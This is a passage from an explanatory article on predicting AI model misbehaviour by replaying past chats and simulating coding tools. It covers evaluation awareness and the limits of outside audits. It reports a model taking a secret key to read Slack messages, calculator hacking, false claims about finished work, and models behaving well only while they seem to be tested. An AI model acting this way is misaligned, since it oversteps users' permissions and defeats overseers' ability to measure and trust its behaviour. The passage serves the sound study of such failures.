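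The same report compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates. This removes any bias the two simulations share. If the simulation always finds half of the real cases, a rise from 10 to 20 appears as a rise from 5 to 10, which is still a doubling. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the simulated GPT-5.6 Sol, but given the GPT-5.4 forecast, this is only weak evidence that the fault is gone.

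### Simulating an agent's tools

Coding agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a request to a website, and each result affects the agent's next step. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The model playing the tools could see:

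- the original conversation, including the results that the tools had returned
- the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed copy where it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- network services, which it could read but not change

To test the realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers had tuned the prompts for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. In later tests with newer models, the rate was about 42%.

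A simulation that looks real could still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so comparisons with real use are better evidence. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its employees used the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, in 34 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the Astra tasks, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

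That is a 53% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 69%. Even with more than 50,000 tasks, the comparison depends on about 100 flagged cases.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means a model recognising that it is being tested. It biases a measured rate if the model behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of the requests it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, its measured rate will be 1.04%. If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its rate in use will be 4.8%, more than four times as high. The measured rate can also be too high, if a model is careless in tests because it thinks nothing there matters.

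Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that someone was testing its behaviour and, separately, for any reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored.

| | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
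|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The simulation is much closer to real use than the traditional tests are, but the first row exaggerates the problem with those tests. The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py", and recognising a mathematics exam doesn't help a model solve it. Awareness matters more in tests of honesty or obedience, where a model can pass by behaving well only while it is watched. The 26.8% comes from tests of this type, designed to reveal scheming. Tests of ability produced no statements of this kind.

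Many of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments, so some of them probably were tests in a sense.

Newer models may be better at recognizing simulations. In the simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, but those came from a mixture of models, so the comparison can't show whether Astra noticed the simulation or raises the possibility of a test more often even in real use. Running the same monitor on Astra's own real traffic would help distinguish these explanations.

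OpenAI also compared the two models only on tasks where neither showed signs of awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This comparison can't rule out awareness that a model doesn't put into words. Transformer, a news site, points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate of awareness may be higher.

Traditional tests have the same problem to a greater degree. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra in six artificial environments and found that the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about whether the model was well behaved.

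### Audits by outsiders

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace them. They had each of three GPT-5-series models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The predicted rates were off by an average of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

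That result is surprisingly good, given that the conversations were two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an outsider estimates 10 cases per 100,000 turns, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110. Such estimates are accurate enough to distinguish common faults from rare ones, but not to check whether a model meets a strict limit.

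GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the replayed WildChat conversations, at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though nobody had seen that fault when the conversations took place. Old prompts can therefore expose a previously unseen fault if the new model is prone to it.

WildChat was much less useful for predicting agent-related faults. In six such categories, including false claims about tools and finished work, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Roughly two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so the sample offers few opportunities for a model to go wrong halfway through a long task.

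Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar faults only slightly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Public prompts also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. For those eleven, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

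Sheahan and Carroll are unsure what that agreement means. Ordinary chats might reveal a tendency towards serious misbehaviour, or both rankings might mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts and poor instruction-following. The judge might also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Nobody has checked the WildChat predictions against another company's real traffic, which only that company could do.

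### What a replay leaves out

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of the product's use. OpenAI left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models. It also left out the API. Suppose the included conversations are 60% of all use and have 10 cases of some fault per 100,000 turns. If the rate in the excluded 40% is 40 per 100,000, the overall rate is 22, more than twice the forecast. Lawyers and accountants often work from attached files, so leaving out those conversations could matter a great deal to them.

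The simulation also generates only one reply, so it doesn't show whether the conversation would recover or get worse once a real user responded. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. But a simulated user would have to write the extra messages, and in the medical trial simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones.

Checking the forecasts after release doesn't check the graders, because the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader misses half of the real cases, the forecast and observed rates might both be 10 per 100,000 when the true rate is 20. False alarms have a similar effect. In its safety report for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found that the model's score on a test of hateful content had dropped from 94.3% to 86.8% because of requests to translate hateful text, which the company's policies allow. People need to grade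 a sample of the replies themselves to find such errors.

Very rare failures won't appear in a sample of this size. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages and still relies on red teaming for anything rarer.

A model that can finish a week of work will attract requests that nobody sent to its predecessor. This gap in past records is the hardest to fill, because developers can look for failures on these requests only once people start using the model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes having reasoning models search real conversations for signs in users' responses that something went wrong. This method would miss mistakes that users don't notice.

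An organisation can avoid some of these problems by replaying its own records, which already include its files and customers. The customer-service office could run its current model and a new one on the same 1,000 past messages, and have a supervisor mark the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose both models succeed on 800 messages, only the new one on 90, only the old one on 40, and neither on 70. The new model scores 89% and the old one 84%. Using the same messages for both reduces the standard error of that five-point difference from about 1.5 points to 1.1, because differences in difficulty between messages affect both models equally.
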